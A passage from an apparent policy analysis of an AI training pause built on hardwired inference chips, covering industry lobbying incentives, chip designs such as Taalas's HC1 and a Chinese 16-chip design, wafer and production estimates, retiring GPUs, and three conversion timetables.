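Volume is another difficulty, because a specialised model would need many users before a chip of its own made sense, however long it stayed useful. Paresh Kharya, who runs Taalas's product business, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting a customised chip in reasonable volumes. By that ratio, the chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million, which its owner could easily afford. Kharya presumably had large models in mind, since the same ratio would give only $10,000 for a model that cost $1 million to train, far too little for a production run.

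A pause would also do less to keep small models from becoming outdated. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, would still allow training runs of fewer than 10²² operations, so better small models would keep appearing. Users of small models might therefore prefer architecture-fixed chips even during the pause.

Small hardwired chips could therefore sell with or without a treaty, and they would give manufacturers and inspectors useful practice. But they would mostly go into devices and narrow business systems, whereas the GPUs that matter most to a pause are in large data centres, running the general-purpose models that companies replace most often.

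### Who would lobby for a pause, and who against

Until hardwired chips sell in quantity, most companies with a commercial interest in AI chips have reason to favor flexible ones. If governments banned chips that can train, MatX would lose its main product, and makers of high-bandwidth memory would lose some of their best customers. Google would have to give up its plans to sell TPUs to other companies. The Decoder reports that Google hopes to capture a tenth of Nvidia's annual revenue with those sales. Nvidia has the most to lose, although it might still be able to sell its Groq chips if the rules allowed chips that can load new models.

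AMD makes GPUs, so a ban on flexible accelerators would destroy much of its AI business. But it also owns the company with the most experience making the chips that would replace them. AMD might reasonably oppose a pause until one looked likely, then lobby for rules that required hardwired chips.

Model developers would be divided too. In *The Taalas Proposition*, losnappas (2026) describes a company that spends heavily to train a model, only for a competitor to serve the published weights more cheaply on hardwired chips, and asks, "Who's left to pay for the training?" Outside a pause, this is a reason for developers to keep their weights secret or license them for a fee. During a pause, the owner of an approved model could collect those fees for years without paying for a successor. The developer of the best approved model might come to like this arrangement. A developer with a slightly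 worse model would have no lawful way to catch up and would probably lobby to end the pause.

The strongest new supporters of the pause would be the companies that had bought the chips. Suppose an operator spends $1 billion on hardwired chips and expects to use them for four years. If the pause ends after one year and a better model draws its customers away, the operator loses the other three years of use it paid for, worth $750 million. It would therefore have a reason to defend the pause in public and to report competitors who broke it.

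The same operator would also have a reason to oppose lifting the pause once researchers knew how to train better models safely, and to play down a flaw that might lead to a recall. Governments could reduce the incentive to play down flaws by insuring owners against recalls. Insurance against the end of the pause would be harder to get right, since it would encourage companies to buy the chips but also weaken their interest in keeping the pause going.

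No large fleet of hardwired chips is in service yet, so all of this is inferred from commercial interests. The companies with the most to gain from a pause would appear only after it had begun, too late to help anyone trying to start one.

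## How fast hardwired chips could replace the accelerators in use

Replacing the world's GPUs with hardwired chips involves four tasks, each with its own timeline. Engineers have to design chips for a model that people will accept, which means one much larger than the HC1's. Factories have to produce a new version of the chip whenever the approved model changes. They also have to make enough chips to run the world's inference, and owners have to take the old accelerators out of service. Taalas's best-known figure, two months from a finished model to a working chip, covers only the second task, producing new versions. The speed of that task would matter least during a pause, because the approved models would seldom change.

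### Designing for a large model

The 8-billion-parameter Llama on the HC1 still appears to be the largest model that anyone has hardwired and made available to the public. In February 2026, Bajic expected a mid-sized reasoning model on the same generation of chip to reach Taalas's labs that spring, with a leading model planned for HC2 in the winter. Winter has only just begun, so HC2 isn't late, but Taalas doesn't appear to have released the mid-sized model either. LeMagIT's coverage of the AMD takeover on 20 November still identified the company by the HC1.

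The most detailed published design for a larger model comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the chipmaker Cambricon. Their 2025 paper, *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, describes 16 chips that would together hold GPT-oss 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters.

The obvious way to hardwire a model is to give every weight its own small multiplying circuit. Liu and colleagues calculate that this would take 176,000 square millimetres of silicon, divided among more than 200 different chips. Each chip needs its own set of photomasks, the plates that carry a circuit's pattern, and the masks alone would cost about $6 billion.

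The alternative design uses the fact that a 4-bit weight can have only 16 values, so the chip multiplies many inputs by the same number. The circuit adds those inputs first and multiplies once, computing a(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) instead of ax₁ + ax₂ + ax₃. For an artificial neuron in GPT-oss, which has 2,880 inputs, this reduces 2,880 multiplications to 16. The weights exist only as wires that connect each input to the group with the right value. Because those wires run in the upper metal layers, all 16 chips can share 60 of their 70 or so photomasks, including the most expensive ones.

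Liu and colleagues estimate that their 16-chip design would cost $184 million to bring into production and $44 million for each later version with new weights. They put the initial cost for a trillion-parameter model at $462 million. The layout passed the standard pre-manufacturing checks, but nobody has made the chips, and the performance figures come from simulation.

Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Taalas needed two and a half years from its founding to launch the HC1. OpenAI's Jalapeño took about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, and SemiAnalysis calls that extremely fast. Neither project had to spread one hardwired model over dozens of chips, which AI Central considers a categorically harder problem than fitting a small model onto one. Scher and Thiergart's estimate that inference-only chips would take at least two years to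 develop and test therefore looks about right for a large model. Even Google's Frozen v2, which would leave the weights replaceable, reportedly won't be ready before 2028.

### What the two months leave out

Taalas can make chips for a new model quickly because it changes only two metal layers. An advanced wafer normally spends about three months in the factory, so the company presumably keeps a stock of wafers that lack only the last layers. Liu and colleagues propose the same practice. Under a pause, factories could begin making unfinished wafers while governments were still deciding which model to approve, then add that model's weights at the end.

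This works only if the new model suits the unfinished chip. Liu and colleagues' $44 million update covers new weights in a model of the same shape. They leave changes to the model's dimensions for future work. Taalas says it can handle any model, but it has publicly shown only one.

The two months also don't include choosing a model, testing it for safety, or checking how much quality it loses when engineers round its weights. A large model also needs more custom photomasks, because each of its chips carries a different slice of the weights. If a model needed 125 chips with two custom layers each, the factory would need 250 custom photomasks instead of two.

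The biggest omission from the two-month figure is production volume. The Weekly Kaitchup describes the two months as ending with working cards, which could mean a handful. AI Central and Futurum both point out that Taalas has yet to prove the figure in volume production.

### How much silicon a large model needs

The HC1 holds 8 billion parameters on 815 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once. A trillion-parameter model at the same density would need 125 such chips. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 63 of them, so one copy of the model would take roughly two wafers if every chip worked, or two and a half if 50 chips on each wafer worked.

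| Design | Parameters per chip | Chips for a trillion parameters | Wafers per copy, at 50 good chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC1 (on sale as a service) | 8 billion | 125 | 2.5 |
| Liu and colleagues (simulated) | 7.5 billion | 133 | 2.7 |
| HC2 (planned) | About 20 billion | 50 | 1, if the chip is the same size |

A finer manufacturing process doesn't guarantee a denser chip. The Chinese design by Liu and colleagues uses a 5-nanometre process and the HC1 an older 6-nanometre one, yet they hold almost the same number of parameters per square millimetre. Nearly a third of the Chinese chip's area is used for working memory, links between chips and other circuits that don't store weights. HC2's improvement is more promising, and it fits Taalas's estimate that DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, would need about 30 chips. Bajic also told The Next Platform that a few tens of chips could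 hold a model with trillions of parameters. At 20 billion parameters per chip, a model with three trillion would take 150 chips, so his claim depends on a further gain in density.

Splitting a model among many chips also makes maintenance harder. If 2 per cent of the chips failed each year, a copy of the model split among 125 chips would lose two or three a year. Each replacement would need to contain the same part of the model as the chip that failed, so an operator would have to keep spares of all 125 kinds, whereas a GPU can replace any other GPU.

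Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their sub-networks for each token, are less suited to hardwired chips than to GPUs. A GPU keeps the idle sub-networks in memory and uses its arithmetic units for the active ones, but a hardwired chip needs separate circuits for every sub-network. GPT-oss activates four of the 128 sub-networks in each layer, so about 97 per cent of those circuits are idle at any moment, which saves power but wastes silicon. Most of the best open models use this design, and training a replacement better suited to hardwiring would require an exception to the pause.

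Long conversations need more memory. Liu and colleagues' 16 chips have about 5 gigabytes of fast memory in total for the intermediate values that the model reuses, and at full speed they process 216 conversations at once. By a rough calculation, that is only enough for a few hundred tokens per conversation. The rest goes into high-bandwidth memory beside each chip, the same scarce component that GPUs need. If large hardwired chips can't do without it, memory and packaging plants could limit their production even if wafers are plentiful. Governments also couldn't close the memory production lines to slow a return to GPUs, because the hardwired chips would need them too.

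### How long factories would need

Let u be the share of installed computing power that inference uses, p a year's production of AI chips as a fraction of the stock, and k the inference output of a wafer of hardwired chips compared with a wafer of GPUs. The time that factories need to match existing inference is then

T = 12u / (pk) months.

If inference uses 60 per cent of the accelerator stock, a year's production equals 60 per cent of that stock, and hardwired chips do three times as much inference per wafer, then T is four months.

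Sixty per cent of Koopmanschap and Barten's 20.2 million chips is about 12 million. If each is the size of an H100, 4 million hardwired chips with three times the output could replace them, which would take about 81,000 wafers. Those chips would be enough for about 32,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model at the HC1's density. On the same assumptions, present production uses about 20,000 wafers a month, which is within the capacity of a single large plant.

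A slide presentation from AMD (2026) gives inference shares of 40 to 60 per cent, and AMD says that inference has now overtaken training, so a 60 per cent share is reasonable but not firmly established. In the same presentation, AMD forecasts that yearly spending on data-centre accelerators will rise from about $200 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030, or 48 per cent a year. If spending had always grown at that rate, next year's purchases would equal 48 per cent of everything bought so far. Each dollar also buys more computing power than it did a year earlier, so 60 per cent may even be too low an estimate of next year's new computing power relative to all that bought so far. However, AMD sells accelerators and so has an incentive to forecast a growing market.

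The assumed threefold output per wafer is the weakest input. AI Central compares Taalas's claimed cost of 0.75 cents per million tokens with roughly two cents on Nvidia's Blackwell, a ratio of about 2.7, but the lower cost may not come from using less silicon. The H100 and the HC1 are almost the same size. An H100 running Llama 3.1 8B for many users at once, at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed, would produce about 25,000 tokens per second. The HC1 produces 17,000 for one user. If that is also its total output, a wafer of HC1s would produce less than a wafer of busy H100s. GPUs often fall well short of 40 per cent during inference, but the comparison shows that a chip can be very fast for one user without making efficient use of factory capacity.

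Liu and colleagues' simulation suggests the opposite. In it, their 16 hardwired chips produce 249,960 tokens per second and an H100 produces 45, which makes each hardwired chip almost 350 times as productive. The H100 figure seems too low for a well-run data centre. GPT-oss uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, and an H100 can read that many 4-bit weights from memory more than a thousand times a second. If serving many users at once raised the H100's output to 5,200 tokens per second, each hardwired chip would be only three times as productive.

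| Change from the starting assumptions | Months of full production |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Inference uses 40 or 80 per cent of the stock | 2.7 or 5.3 |
| Yearly production is 30 or 100 per cent of the stock | 8 or 2.4 |
| Hardwired chips match GPUs per wafer, or produce ten times as much | 12 or 1.2 |
| Hardwired chips get only half the wafers | 8 |
| Inference uses 80 per cent, production is 30 per cent, and output per wafer is equal | 32 |

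Factories would also take time to reach full production. If output rose steadily from zero to full capacity over a year, four months' worth of full production would take nearly ten months to make. Even so, design would usually take longer than manufacture. With two years of design and testing, and the other inputs unchanged, manufacture would take longer only if hardwired chips produced less than about two-thirds as much per wafer as GPUs. That is possible for a mixture-of-experts model with long conversations.

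Factories might start making hardwired chips before the GPU production lines are available. The HC1's manufacturing process is a generation older than the H100's, and the custom layers in Liu and colleagues' design don't need extreme ultraviolet lithography. Older plants could therefore make some of the chips, or finish wafers that newer plants had started.

The calculation assumes that demand for inference stays at today's level. If demand doubled by the time the chips were ready, production would take twice as long. Governments could let prices rise instead, but then fewer people would get the benefits that were supposed to make the pause tolerable.

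### Getting the old chips out of service

Flexible accelerators would leave service slowly if nobody forced them out. Meta's record of training Llama 3.1 405B gives a rough idea of how often they fail. Over 54 days, a cluster of 16,384 H100s had 220 interruptions that Meta traced to a GPU or its memory, a rate of about 9 per cent a year. Some of those GPUs presumably returned to service after a repair or restart. Even if every failure had been permanent, at that rate half the stock would last more than seven years, and a tenth would still be running after 24.

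Owners normally replace their chips with better ones much sooner. Suppose they retire every accelerator at five years old and 9 per cent fail each year before then. If the stock had been growing by 60 per cent a year when production stopped, more than a third of the chips would be less than a year old at that point. About 69 per cent of the stock would still be in service two years later, 51 per cent after three years and 28 per cent after four.

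A pause would weaken the usual reason to retire GPUs, because no better ones would arrive. Savings on electricity wouldn't justify replacing them either, so owners might run their GPUs until they broke.

Governments could remove a large part of the stock of accelerators as soon as a pause began. If 40 per cent of computing power goes to training and experiments, most of that share would no longer have a lawful use. Inspectors could seal those chips, except the ones safety researchers kept, without ending any service the public uses. Governments would be tempted to use the chips for inference instead, because services would improve and nobody would have to pay compensation. But the whole stock of flexible chips would then have to stay in service until hardwired chips could replace it.

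The remaining 60 per cent could be retired only as fast as replacements arrived. Paperwork and transport wouldn't slow the process much. Twenty million chips, at eight to a server, would fill about 2.5 million servers, so retiring them all in a year would mean processing some 6,900 a day worldwide. Sealing a server on site would be quicker than shipping it to a shredder, but only destruction would prevent a government from seizing it later.

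A buyback would be expensive. At $40,000 each, 20.2 million chips would cost about $800 billion new. Most of the present stock is young, so if a chip's value fell evenly to zero over five years, the stock would still be worth about $550 billion. Forcing owners to destroy their chips without compensation would save that money but turn the owners against the pause.

The terms of the offer would matter as much as its size. A fixed payment per chip would attract the oldest ones first, since their owners would lose least by giving them up. The newest chips are the most useful for training, so governments would do better to pay according to computing power and set an early deadline for those chips.

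### When Bitcoin miners changed their chips

Bitcoin mining went through a similar change, which the network recorded. Miners compete to find numbers that pass a mathematical test, and software adjusts the test's difficulty about every two weeks so that someone succeeds roughly every ten minutes. The difficulty therefore tracks the miners' total computing power.

Until the end of 2012, GPUs supplied most of the Bitcoin network's computing power. In January 2013 Avalon delivered the first machines built around chips that could do only Bitcoin's calculation. Each made more than 60 billion attempts per second, compared with less than one billion for a good GPU. Bitcoin's difficulty, which adjusts to the network's total power, rose about 400-fold during 2013. Even if every machine in use at the start of the year had kept running, they would have supplied less than 1 per cent of the network's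 power by December.

The example supports the view that design time limits how fast hardware can be replaced. Butterfly Labs, a competitor, took orders in mid-2012 for delivery later that year but shipped its first machines months late, in 2013. Once working designs existed, factories produced enough machines within a year to make nearly all the older equipment obsolete.

AI accelerators are unlikely to be replaced that quickly. Bitcoin's dedicated machines outperformed a GPU by a factor of 60 or more, not three. They also reduced the income of everyone who didn't have one, because the network divided a fixed number of coins among miners according to their computing power. A new hardwired chip would cut the earnings of existing GPUs only if it greatly lowered the price of tokens. The engineering was also easier for Bitcoin, because its test never changes and Avalon could use small chips made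 by a process that was already long out of date.

Bitcoin miners replaced their GPUs in a year, and nobody had to collect the old ones. Many owners used them to mine other currencies or sold them to gamers. That was harmless, but in a hardwired pause, a GPU no longer used to serve chatbots could still train a model, so the old GPUs would have to be collected.

### Three timetables

These timetables start on the day governments decide to convert. They use the same 60 per cent figures for inference and yearly production, and allow a year for output to build up. They assume that demand stays level and that, from the first day, factories make only enough flexible chips to replace those leaving service. The other inputs are judgements rather than measurements.

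| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 120 billion parameters, on six HC2-type chips | A trillion parameters, on 50 HC2-type chips | A trillion parameters, on 125 or more chips with high-bandwidth memory |
| Design and testing | 9 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| Making and installing the first batch | 4 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Output per wafer, compared with GPUs | 3 times | 2 times | 0.75 times |
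| Share of today's AI wafers | All | Half | Half |
| Producing enough chips | 10 months | 18 months | 38 months |
| Hardwired chips match today's inference after | 23 months | 4 years | 7 years 8 months |
| Removal of flexible chips | Compulsory, as each replacement starts work | Buyback that ends six months later | Voluntary, at five years old |
| Nearly all flexible chips gone after | 2 years | 4½ years | 9½ years |

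The **fast** timetable depends on HC2 working much as Taalas planned, and on AMD putting the team on this job instead of tailoring GPUs for large customers, as Futurum expects. The public would also have to accept a fairly small model. People used to the best models of 2026 would notice the difference, so governments might have to keep some supervised GPUs running for harder work. Nine months is very little time to make even a six-chip system reliable.

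The **middle** timetable is the most plausible of the three if governments treat the conversion as a priority but not as a wartime emergency. It allows two years for design, with 16 months to reach tape-out, as OpenAI managed with Jalapeño, and eight months to find and correct faults. It also assumes half of today's wafers, which is a guess at how many memory, packaging and political resistance would allow.

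The **slow** timetable uses the upper end of Scher and Thiergart's range for design time and assumes that large hardwired chips use silicon inefficiently. Factories keep replacing worn-out GPUs until the first hardwired batch is ready, four and a half years in, and the last of those GPUs stay in use for another five years. If governments also failed to cap production, and factories kept adding 12 million flexible chips a year over those first four and a half years, there would be nearly 55 million more to collect.

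Delay would also make each remaining GPU more dangerous, unless governments restricted research as well. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then after four and a half years a tenth of today's accelerators could do 14 times as much as all of them can now.

Governments could start designing the chips before reaching an agreement. Liu and colleagues put the cost of a trillion-parameter system at $462 million, about a sixth of what AMD paid for Taalas, and a single country could fund it without a treaty. If governments already had a tested design, the middle timetable would fall to two and a half years after an agreement. The engineers would have to guess which model the agreement would approve. But if they got its dimensions right, factories could start on the wafers at once and leave only the last metal layers until the choice of model was final.
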